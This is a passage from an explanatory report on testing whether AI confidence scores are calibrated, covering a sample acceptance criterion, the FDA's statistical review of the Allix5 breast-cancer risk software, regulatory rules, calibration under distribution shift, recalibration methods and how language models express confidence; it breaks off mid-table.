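Each subgroup needs enough cases of its own, which increases the total number required. The buyer doesn't have to tighten the limits to allow for the number of subgroups, because a system that breaks the limit in one subgroup has at most about a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most that chance of passing overall. But adding subgroups makes a good system more likely to fail. A system with an 80% chance of passing in each of three subgroups would pass all three only 51% of the time.

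### Published limits and their grounds

A published pass range for the calibration slope is hard to find. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, a guide to testing medical models on new patients, suggests that specifying acceptable calibration in advance may help. Riley and colleagues recommend a confidence interval for the slope that is 0.2 or 0.3 wide, a choice they call subjective. That width is a target for how precisely to measure the slope and doesn't specify how close to 1 the slope should be.

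Without a limit agreed in advance, researchers can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the result. *Risk factors for invasive fungal infections after kidney transplantation* reports a slope of 0.81 on 223 new patients and calls the model's calibration acceptable. The psychosis study reports "some miscalibration", even though its slope was closer to 1, at 0.86. The transplant study is also much weaker evidence, because only 27 of its patients had an infection. Its intercept was −0.43, which the study describes as a minor overestimation of risk. If that intercept comes from a regression with the slope held at 1, the odds of infection were only about 65% of what the model predicted.

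Valentin gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.05 for tolerances on forecast intervals and calls it a pragmatic engineering judgement. An ECE limit of 0.05 and a slope range of 0.8 to 1.2 have no better basis unless a buyer can connect them to costs. A conventional limit is still useful because it prevents a vendor from deciding after the test what counts as good enough. But a system just inside the limit may still be unsafe to rely on.

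### A complete criterion for the example

The following criterion would suit a buyer whose operators see scores like those in the invented test, if accepting a wrong output costs L and checking an output costs 0.1L.

1. **Event.** An output is correct if it matches the answer that two reviewers reach independently, without seeing the system's answer or score. A third reviewer settles disagreements. Cases that remain unsettled count as wrong.
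2. **Population.** The buyer draws 3,000 cases at random from those its operators handled in the past 12 months. The vendor has had no access to them.
3. **Score.** The tester uses the whole percentage that the system displays beside its answer. In calculating the slope and intercept, 100% becomes 99.5%. The system fails if more than 1% of its outputs have no score. The remaining calculations leave out any that do not.
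4. **Accepted outputs.** Among outputs displayed at 90% or more, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy is at least 90%.
5. **ECE.** The tester uses absolute gaps and five bins of equal width from 50% to 100%, and puts a score on a boundary in the higher bin. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is at most 0.05.
6. **Slope and intercept.** The 95% interval for the slope lies entirely between 0.8 and 1.2, and the 95% interval for the intercept lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.
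7. **Subgroups.** The requirement for accepted outputs also holds separately for day and night cases. Each group contains at least 300 accepted outputs, and the buyer draws extra cases if necessary.
8. **Attempts.** Each software version gets one test. A revised version gets new cases.

The invented test is too small for this criterion, but its results show how the system would probably fare.

| Requirement | Result in the invented test | Verdict |
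|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of accepted outputs: lower bound at least 0.90 | 0.88, lower bound 0.85 | fail |
| ECE: upper bound at most 0.05 | 0.048, upper bound 0.070 | fail |
| Slope: interval within 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.63, interval 0.46 to 0.79 | fail |
| Intercept: interval within −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.28, interval −0.43 to −0.12 | fail |

With 3,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated system with the same scores would pass the whole criterion about three times in four, and would fail mostly on the slope. A buyer who finds that too strict can pay for more cases or widen the slope range, which is a convention. The requirement for accepted outputs is based on the buyer's costs, so relaxing it would mean knowingly accepting outputs that would cost less to check than to accept unchecked.

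## What regulators and defence testers require

Like a private buyer, a regulator who wants trustworthy confidence scores has to decide which cases to test, which statistic to use, how much error to tolerate and who bears the burden of proof. In May 2025 the FDA decided all four for Allix5, a program that predicts breast cancer, and published enough detail for outsiders to recompute much of the test. Most other rules require evidence about accuracy or uncertainty but let the developer choose the statistic and the error limit.

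### The approval of Allix5

Allix5 analyses a screening mammogram and displays the probability that the woman will develop or be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. According to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*, the software works separately from the radiologist's reading, and patients can also receive the percentage. Doctors compare the percentage with thresholds in clinical guidelines, such as 1.7% or 3.0%, and typically recommend extra screening or other preventive measures for women above them.

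Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, has republished the FDA's summary of its decision. The developer, Clairity, trained the model on 365,916 exams from 22 sites and tested it on 77,511 exams of 44,112 patients from five other sites in Georgia, Texas and California.

In the study, Allix5 had to meet two co-primary endpoints, discrimination and calibration. For discrimination, measured on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be at least 0.64, a goal based on the performance of older risk models. Allix5 scored 0.70, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.72.

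Measuring calibration was harder than it is for smoke alerts, because a cancer could have begun at any time between a woman's last clear exam and her biopsy, and some women never came back for a later exam. Clairity therefore used the Turnbull estimate, a statistical method that allows for these gaps, to work out how many women in each group had cancer within five years.

### Why a small p-value meant a pass

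Clairity tested calibration with a modified Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino test, a relative of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test for outcomes that take years to appear.

1. Sort the exams by score and divide them into ten equal groups.
2. In each group, subtract the estimated cancer rate from the mean score.
3. Square the difference and divide it by the variance of the estimated rate.
4. Add up the ten results.

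If a model is perfectly calibrated, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 18.3 in 5% of tests. In the ordinary version of the test, a sum above 18.3 counts as evidence of miscalibration. Allix5's sum was 21.7, so it would have failed.

The modified version starts from the opposite hypothesis, as in equivalence testing. Before the study, Clairity set a tolerance for each group, meaning the largest difference between score and cancer rate that would be clinically acceptable. The null hypothesis was that the true difference in every group was exactly at this limit. If that were so, the sum would average 10 plus a quantity called the noncentrality parameter:

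λ = Σ (tolerance² / variance of the estimated rate), added over the ten groups.

For the whole study population λ was 121.25, so a model at the limit of tolerance would have an average sum of about 131. The p-value is the probability that such a model would get a sum no larger than the one observed, so a small p-value is evidence that the miscalibration is within the tolerance. The FDA required a p-value below 0.025, which by the usual approximation meant a sum below about 90. Allix5's sum was 21.7, with a p-value below 0.0001.

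The two versions of the test are consistent with each other. With 77,511 exams, Clairity could detect small errors in the scores and also show that they were small compared with the tolerance.

How strict this was depends on the tolerances, which the public summary shows only as dashed lines on a plot, without values. The noncentrality parameter of 121.25, spread over ten groups, suggests a typical tolerance of roughly 3.5 standard errors. The standard errors ranged from about 0.11 percentage points in the lowest group to 0.37 in the highest. If every tolerance were 3.5 standard errors, they would range from about 0.4 to 1.3 points, but Clairity could have divided them differently. Outsiders can therefore confirm that Allix5 passed, but they can't easily judge whether the margin was sensible.

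### Groups in which Clairity did not demonstrate calibration

Clairity repeated the test in subgroups. The fourth column of the table shows 10 + λ, the average sum for a model whose errors are exactly at the tolerance.

| Group | Exams | Sum | Average sum at the tolerance | p-value | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77,511 | 21.7 | 131.3 | < 0.0001 | demonstrated |
| White | 34,743 | 26.9 | 66.1 | 0.0016 | demonstrated |
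| Black | 28,931 | 24.8 | 53.3 | 0.0107 | demonstrated |
| Hispanic | 7,617 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 0.0139 | demonstrated |
| Under 50 | 20,156 | 24.7 | 44.4 | 0.0498 | not demonstrated |
| 65 and over | 22,045 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 0.5202 | not demonstrated |
| Asian | 5,735 | 13.5 | 21.8 | 0.1830 | not demonstrated |
| Breast implants | 1,738 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 0.1153 | not demonstrated |

The four failures have different causes. The sum for women with implants was 5.5, below the average for a perfectly calibrated model. But with 1,738 exams, a badly calibrated model could easily have produced a sum that low too. The result for Asian women is similar, though less extreme. In both groups the main problem is too little data.

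Women aged 65 and over had more than 22,000 exams. Their sum of 46.8 is almost exactly what a model at the limit of tolerance would produce, so their scores probably have errors about as large as Clairity was willing to accept. Women under 50 fall in between: their scores show clear signs of miscalibration, but the p-value is not far above the limit.

The ordinary test would have reversed several of these results. The model would have failed for the whole population and for White and Black women, where the evidence for it was strongest, because their sums are all above 18.3. It would have passed for Asian women and women with implants, where the evidence was weakest.

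Failing in these four groups did not block the approval. The formal requirements applied to the whole population, White women and Black women, and to a further analysis that excluded women who already had cancer. The FDA attributed the subgroup failures to some combination of chance, small samples and a possible lack of effectiveness. It required a warning that Clairity had not demonstrated the software's effectiveness for women with implants, and it required the user manual to report subgroup results.

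### A pass overall and an error at the top

The analysis without existing cancers excluded women with a suspicious mammogram and a biopsy that confirmed cancer within 90 days. That removed only 439 exams, 0.6% of the total, but greatly changed the results for the highest scores. The ECE and slope in the table come from the published averages for the ten groups, so values based on individual scores could differ somewhat.

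| | All exams | Without existing cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, top tenth | 9.05% | 8.65% |
| Estimated cancer rate, top tenth | 9.19% | 5.73% |
| Sum in the calibration test | 21.7 | 95.3 |
| p-value | < 0.0001 | 0.0174 |
| ECE | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Calibration slope | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Scores in the top tenth are almost exactly right when all exams are included, but about one and a half times too high when existing cancers are excluded. Some women in this group already have a tumour that shows on the mammogram, and their true risk is far above their score. The others have a lower risk than their score implies, so the two errors cancel when all exams are included.

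A doctor can usually tell women who have a current cancer from those who don't. The software's instructions are to consider the score only after the radiologist has read the mammogram, so the doctor already knows whether the images looked suspicious. The FDA also considered the analysis that excluded existing cancers more relevant to the software's benefits and risks. Women with a current cancer go on to treatment whatever their score, while the score can affect screening and prevention for everyone else.

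Allix5 also passed this analysis, but narrowly. The top tenth contributed about 82 of the total of 95.3, and the limit was just under 100. With the other nine groups unchanged, Allix5 would have failed if the gap in the top group had been about 3.0 percentage points instead of 2.92. The summary says that the test establishes agreement only "in an average sense", so small errors in nine groups can offset a large one in the tenth.

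The FDA argued that the error would seldom change a patient's care. Guidelines recommend extra screening or prevention at thresholds well below 5%, so a woman whose score is 8.65% and whose true risk is 5.73% would get the same advice at either figure. The cost calculation for acceptance limits uses the same reasoning, which works less well for decisions without a fixed threshold. The FDA listed anxiety, unnecessary screening and unnecessary preventive drugs as possible harms of overestimated risk, and a woman weighing a drug's side effects might well decide differently at 6% than at 9%.

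The label and the software's output advise caution with scores above 5%. High scores "may tend to significantly overestimate risk, particularly scores above 10%". The warning does not give the size of the overestimate, so a doctor who sees 12% has no better number to use. A similar warning did not significantly improve accuracy in the Singapore experiments, which is a reason to doubt that this one will help, although volunteers judging photographs may react differently from doctors.

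An ECE limit of 0.05 would have been useless here, because only about 3.2% of the exams led to cancer within five years, and a program that displayed 0% for every woman would pass with an ECE of 0.032. The slope is more informative. When the existing cancers are left out, Allix5's ECE hardly changes, but its slope falls from 0.98 to 0.82, a sign that the scores have become too extreme. For rare events, a limit on ECE needs to be much smaller than the event rate, or the buyer should use relative errors or log odds instead.

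Leaving out the existing cancers also weakens the results for subgroups. Of the 13 subgroups in the FDA's published results for this analysis, only White women and women scanned on one of the two mammography systems had p-values below 0.025. For Black women, the p-value rose from 0.0107 to 0.5915. For women under 50, it was 0.9622, so a model at the limit of tolerance would usually have done better. The FDA's conclusion that calibration was acceptable for Black and Hispanic women refers to the analysis that includes existing cancers, although the agency had explained why the analysis without them matters more to patients.

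### Rules for later devices of the same type

Allix5 had no predecessor on the market, so Clairity used the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new category for a device and sets rules for it. In its order of 30 May 2025, the FDA (2025) placed Allix5 and similar software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, subject to "special controls". Any later product of this type has to meet the same controls.

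The order requires developers to measure both discrimination and calibration. They must compare predicted with observed risk at every level of risk likely to occur among the device's intended patients, so reporting only an average isn't enough. The order doesn't name a calibration statistic or set a numerical threshold. Developers must set their performance goals before the study and justify them clinically.

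Developers must also analyse calibration by study site, relevant demographic subgroup and imaging system. They must include the results on the label and list any groups for whom the software may not work as expected. They need a plan to monitor the product's performance after it goes on sale, find the causes of any change and tell users how well it currently performs.

A separate control requires reproducible scores, which even perfect calibration does not guarantee, because calibration concerns only the average outcome at each score. Clairity randomly altered each of 102 exams ten times to imitate repeat mammograms. The standard deviation of the scores for the same exam averaged 17.5% of their mean. At a score of 1.7%, that would be about 0.3 percentage points, enough to move a woman across a guideline threshold.

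The FDA's order lists over-reliance on the output and misinterpretation by users or patients among the risks to health, but its only remedies for them are labelling and monitoring, whereas its remedies for inaccurate scores include clinical testing. Clairity's study tested the software on its own and didn't examine what doctors did with the percentages. It therefore provides evidence that the displayed number matches the true frequency, at least on average, but not that doctors make better decisions because of it.

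Other companies will have to meet the same controls. *Lunit Submits 510(k) Application for Image-Based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (Lee, 2025) reports that the South Korean company Lunit had applied to sell a similar five-year model and expected a decision in 2026. The 510(k) route requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The special controls set no numerical tolerance, so Lunit could justify a different one from Clairity's, and two products could pass with different amounts of error.

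### Observed risk in place of a calibration test

The FDA doesn't require a calibration test for every program that displays a risk. ArteraAI Breast examines images of tumour tissue to estimate the risk that an early breast cancer will spread to distant parts of the body. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software calculates a risk score that is not a probability. The report to the doctor also gives the share of validation patients with scores in the same range whose cancer spread.

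| Score range | Validation patients | Cancer spread within 5 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 to 25 | 463 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.7% |
| 25 to 30 | 364 | 1.4% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| 30 to 50 | 341 | 6.6% | 4.4% to 9.9% |
| 50 to 68 | 103 | 15.6% | 9.8% to 24.1% |

These percentages match the validation data by construction, just as scores do when a tester replaces each one with the actual accuracy of its bin. Their calibration error on those 1,271 patients is therefore zero, which is not evidence that they are calibrated for other patients. Testing that would require comparing the percentages with outcomes in a new group.

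The subgroup results suggest why such a test would be useful. Among patients the software classed as high risk, the cancer had spread within ten years in 20.1% of White patients but only 6.4% of African American patients. If that difference is real, the overall figure of 16.6% for high-risk patients is too low for White patients and much too high for African American patients. However, the high-risk class included only 63 African American patients, and the cancer spread in only four of them, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

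The advantage of this method is that a doctor who sees "15.6% of similar patients in the validation study" knows the figure is a count from a particular study. The interval from 9.8% to 24.1% also shows how little data supports the highest risks, which a single percentage such as Allix5's does not.

### The FDA's calibration software and draft guidance

In May 2026 the FDA added its calibration software, Calzone, to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. Calzone computes both ECE and Cox's slope and intercept, along with the maximum calibration error, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, the integrated calibration index and Spiegelhalter's Z, a test based on the Brier score. It gives confidence intervals and draws calibration curves with bins the tester chooses. It can also adjust for differences in disease prevalence between the test data and the patients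 who will use the device.

The catalogue entry sets no pass mark for any of these statistics, and developers don't have to use the software. It helps prevent disputes about arithmetic, because a developer and a reviewer who run the same code with the same settings on the same cases will get the same answer, though they still need to agree on the settings. Unlike the test used for Allix5, the Hosmer–Lemeshow and Spiegelhalter tests take perfect calibration as their null hypothesis. A developer who wants to show that an error is within a tolerance could instead compare the confidence intervals with that tolerance.

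The FDA warns that the results can be misleading if the test data contain wrong labels or don't represent the patients who will use the device. The agency tested the package mainly on simulated data, checking that it computes the statistics correctly and that its tests have the right error rates.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) suggests that software for predicting the course of a disease "may need" a calibration analysis, among other methods. More generally, it asks developers to describe the uncertainty of a device's outputs, which helps reviewers interpret them, and to explain any recalibration. These passages do not specify a calibration statistic or set a limit.

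Its advice on study design is more specific, and much of it would also suit a buyer's contract. Developers should set criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically, keep the test data from the people who build the model, and record which version they tested. They should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically significant result only if the developer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, a "reasonable" number is enough, so inconclusive results like Allix5's for women with implants are likely.

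The draft also recommends judging the person and the device together in some cases. For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, in which doctors work with and without the software. Such a study can detect over-reliance because it measures the doctors' decisions. Allix5 is an exception to this usual practice because it predicts future disease and is not supposed to influence how the mammogram is read.

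The draft's monitoring requirements are weaker than those in the Allix5 order. The FDA encourages developers to track performance after a product goes on sale, but it doesn't require a monitoring plan for most 510(k) applications unless the special controls for that device type do.

The draft is not binding, and even a final version would only make recommendations. The FDA put finishing it on its B-list for fiscal 2026, the lower of two priority levels. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that guidance on AI was among the priorities for fiscal 2027. That may refer to the final version of this draft.

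### European law and international standards

The EU's AI Act has no calibration requirement. Its Articles 13 to 15 cover high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, including the metrics, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

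Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't mention the tendency to rely too little on one, so a provider could comply with its wording by making operators more suspicious of every output, including correct ones.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions. A provider could truthfully declare that 88% of a system's outputs are correct while the system displays 99% confidence beside each one. A regulator might object that this display prevents operators from interpreting the output correctly, but the three articles specify no calibration statistic or numerical threshold.

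These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

International standards mostly regulate the developer's process. ISO 14971, a standard on risk management for medical devices listed in the ArteraAI Breast decision, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems and sets no performance limit for a product. A certificate of compliance with either standard is therefore not evidence that a system's predictions with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

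### Aviation and defence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In it, EASA treats confidence as something to monitor during operation and asks for users to be trained in what to do when the monitor reports a problem. The paper sets no general limit on calibration error. Such a monitor works only if the scores fall when the system is likely to be wrong. If a system remains 95% confident about inputs unlike any in its training data, the monitor will not raise an alarm, so an applicant would need to test the scores on difficult and unfamiliar cases as well as routine ones.

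American defence policy puts more emphasis on the operator. The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. It does not specify a calibration statistic or limit the error of a displayed confidence score.

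The department has operational testing, which the Allix5 approval lacked. US law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The department's Manual 5000.101 covers such testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers can watch what trained operators do when the displayed confidence is high but wrong, evidence that most experiments with volunteers lack. Before 2003, such a test might have revealed the habit of trusting the Patriot system without question.

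Field tests, however, are a poor way to measure calibration itself. In the invented example, estimating a slope to within 0.1 took about 2,750 cases, and few programmes could run that many realistic engagements. A defence buyer would need a large set of recorded cases to check the scores and a smaller number of exercises to check how operators use them.

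## Whether a passed test still holds in use

Even a well-designed acceptance test covers only the cases the tester collected. Operators then use the system on later cases, often in other places or weather, and sometimes with newer software. The fourth premise of the argument for reliance is that scores still match frequencies in all these later cases.

### When only the share of positive cases changes

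Calibration can fail even if neither the system nor what it detects changes. Suppose a smoke detector gives every picture a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of smoke. Half of the 1,000 test pictures contain smoke, but only a tenth of pictures do in actual use. Smoke looks the same as it did in the test, so the detector still gives 0.9 to 90% of the pictures with smoke and 10% of those without it.

| 1,000 pictures | With smoke | Without smoke | Share with smoke |
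|---|---|---|---|
| Test, score 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Test, score 0.1 | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Use, score 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Use, score 0.1 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

The detector was perfectly calibrated in the test, but its ECE in use is 0.144. An operator who sends a crew out for every alert above 85% without checking would waste half the trips.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error for any score:

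true odds in use = odds implied by the score × (odds of smoke in use / odds of smoke in the test).

A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9. The odds of smoke were 1 in the test and are 1/9 in use, so the true odds at that score are now 9 × 1/9 = 1, a probability of 50%. Every score is too high by the same 2.20 in log odds. The calibration slope is therefore still exactly 1, and the error appears only in the intercept, which is now −2.20.

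Testers may create this mismatch deliberately. Fires are so rare among the wildfire cameras' hundreds of thousands of daily scans that a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, so a tester adds pictures of known fires. The FDA's Calzone software can use the formula above to adjust for such a difference in prevalence, the share of positive cases, but the adjustment works only if positive cases look the same in both settings. If fires in use are smaller and fainter than those in the test, the detector will miss more of them and the formula will give the wrong answer.

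A change in the mix of inputs needs a different correction. The detector that was overconfident in fog and underconfident in clear weather had an ECE of zero when half of its alerts came in fog. If 80% come in fog, outputs scored 0.92 are correct 88% of the time, outputs scored 0.60 are correct 51% of the time, and the ECE is 0.066. A tester could have predicted this from the original test by weighting each foggy case by 1.6 and each clear one by 0.4. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), such reweighting requires that the chance of each outcome stay the same for any given input. It also requires that the test include every kind of input that occurs in use, so it cannot work here if the test had no foggy pictures.

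### How much calibration degrades when inputs change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested two image classifiers on pictures with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. It compared networks without recalibration, networks with temperature scaling fitted on undistorted pictures, and ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

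| | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped on distorted CIFAR-10 images, but its ECE was still 0.18 or more for a quarter of the distortions. On corrupted data about online advertisements, it raised the median ECE slightly, from 0.097 to 0.113.

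Newer networks can fail in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial pictures, adding artificial cloud at five levels from about 20% to full cover. On clear pictures, average accuracy was 0.84 and average ECE was under 0.04, so a typical network would have met a limit of 0.05. At the third cloud level, average accuracy fell to 0.34 and all but one network had an ECE above 0.2. Under full cloud, average accuracy was 0.15 and ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost all of the calibration error was overconfidence.

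The clear-weather test also didn't show which network to choose for cloudy places. The correlation between the networks' ECE rankings on clear pictures and at the third level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not make up for the calibration lost under cloud. A more elaborate classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

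The clouds were synthetic. The middle levels of cloud are more worrying than solid cloud, because an operator can see that a picture of solid cloud is useless but may still trust a partly clouded one. Motion blur did much less harm, and 13 of the 16 networks still had an ECE below 0.2 at the third level.

Hekler and colleagues found that changed inputs can improve the calibration of recent image classifiers that are underconfident on familiar pictures. Such inputs usually lower accuracy more than confidence, which brings the two closer together in an underconfident network. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test pictures, the ECE of these networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Recalibrating on familiar pictures removes the underconfidence that offsets the loss of accuracy. On the two most severe levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised the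 ECE of EVA, one of the recent networks, by 0.018 and 0.034.

Premise 4 is therefore reasonable only for conditions that the test covered. A low ECE on clean data is weak evidence of good calibration under other conditions, so a buyer who expects fog, worn cameras or a new region needs a separate result for each.

### What recalibration does

A vendor whose system fails a calibration test will usually recalibrate it. The two simplest methods adjust the scores with one or two numbers. A classifier first computes a raw output g for each possible answer, and temperature scaling divides all of these by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

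probability of answer i = exp(g_i / T) / Σ_j exp(g_j / T).

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) explains that the developer chooses the temperature T that makes the outcomes of a separate set of validation cases most probable. With two possible answers, whose logits are g_1 and g_2, the log odds are (g_1 − g_2)/T, so the method divides the log odds of every score by T, which is the same as applying a slope of 1/T. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so on the log odds scale it is the same line that testers fit to find the calibration slope.

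The table shows the results of applying both methods to the invented test of 1,000 cases. The best T is 1.37, and the Platt line has a slope of 0.63 and a constant of 0.20.

| Original score | Accuracy | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
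| **ECE: 0.048** | | **0.020** | **0.008** |

Temperature scaling moves every score towards 0.5, so it corrects the top of the range but makes the lowest scores worse. Neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling changes discrimination, but the choice between them matters at a threshold of 90%. A screen with whole percentages would show the top group as 90% after temperature scaling and 89% after Platt scaling. Outputs in this group are correct 88% of the time. An operator who accepts everything displayed at 90% or more would keep accepting them after temperature scaling but would check them after Platt scaling.

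The new ECE of 0.008 is implausibly low, since even a perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance on 1,000 fresh cases. The figure is lower because the developer fitted the line to the same outcomes the tester used to judge it. That fit also makes the slope 1 and the intercept 0 on these cases.

Fresh cases could give a very different result. The 95% interval for the original slope ran from 0.46 to 0.79. If the true slope is at the lower or upper end of that interval, the recalibrated scores have a slope of 0.46/0.63 = 0.73 or 0.79/0.63 = 1.25, both outside an acceptance range of 0.8 to 1.2. A buyer should therefore treat a recalibrated system as a new version and test it on cases that the developer didn't use.

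### The case against routine recalibration

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues against adjusting a medical model before anyone knows why it is miscalibrated. In its hypothetical example, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the predictions don't match its patients' outcomes and recalibrates the model. The mismatch arose because pathologists at the two hospitals examine tissue differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too.

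The smoke detector would have the same problem if the low share of smoke pictures is seasonal and a vendor recalibrates in winter, so that the screen shows 50% where it used to show 90%. When the share returns to its level in the test, nine out of ten of those alerts will be fires, but the screen will still show 50%, and operators will waste time checking them.

Swaminathan and colleagues collect published cases in which researchers looked for the cause of poor calibration. A prostate cancer model underestimated risk, perhaps because doctors had begun taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, or because the original study had recorded every family history of the disease, while ordinary medical records tend to mention only the serious ones. Two dementia models underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones, even after researchers had refitted the intercept. The researchers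 attributed this to the models having been built on younger patients, since the link between dementia and factors such as cholesterol varies with age.

Most of these explanations are plausible guesses that nobody tested by changing the suspected cause. Swaminathan and colleagues admit that finding causes takes expertise and data that many hospitals lack, and they don't oppose recalibration once someone has looked for the cause. Their advice is harder to follow when operators are already acting on wrong scores. A vendor could then recalibrate as a stopgap, keep the original scores on file, and retest when it knows the cause.

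### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier computes a probability for each answer, but a language model writes text, so its developer has to decide what to display as confidence. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) lists three sources: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers.

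**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the probability of the letter the model chose. For other questions, the tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model assigns to "True".

For **stated confidence**, the tester asks the model to write a percentage beside its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a mixture of the first two methods. The model starts to write a decimal, and the tester averages over the ten digits that could follow the point, counting each as the midpoint of its range (9 as 0.95) and weighting it by its token probability. If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability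 of 0.1, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88.

To measure agreement, the tester asks the same question many times and counts how often the most common answer appears. If seven out of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7.

Token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and stated percentages can disagree because they measure different things. *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out that token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data. A model that could phrase a correct answer in five ways may give each a low probability. Agreement ignores phrasing, but a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time and score 100%. A stated percentage is generated like any other text, and the model may have learned to write "95%" out of habit. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026),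 models that are small by current standards (3 to 9 billion parameters) state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence score on 50 difficult science questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True"), but stated confidence was the best guide to which answers to withhold. With 50 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a usable percentage for only three. A good result for one kind of confidence is little evidence about another, so a buyer should test the kind that operators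 will see.

### How well calibrated language models are

The best-known early measurement of how post-training affects calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. After the model's initial training on text, its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After post-training, which used human feedback to turn the model into an assistant, the ECE was 0.074. With a limit of 0.05, the model would have passed before post-training and failed after it. Later research cited in *Position* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, can also make models' stated confidence less calibrated.

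The most widely reported calibration figures for current models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Models state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and the leaderboard shows root-mean-square calibration error beside accuracy. When the benchmark first appeared, errors were above 80 percentage points and accuracy was below 10%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) still reported errors above 70 for most models. Even among the leading models, accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. On Scale Labs' November 2026 leaderboard, the most accurate model answered 54.8% of questions correctly and had an error of 39. The second answered 46.5% correctly and had an error of 20, while the third was almost as accurate as the second but had an error of 51.

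All of these errors are far above any limit a buyer would set, but the choice of questions exaggerates them. The benchmark includes only questions that several leading models had failed or, for multiple-choice questions, had answered no better than chance. A model that is calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on questions selected because models get them wrong. A buyer can use the leaderboard to compare models, but not to judge how far to trust "90%" on routine work.

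Other tests from 2026 had more mixed results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models to read values from pictures of charts and tables, and each model gave 102 answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
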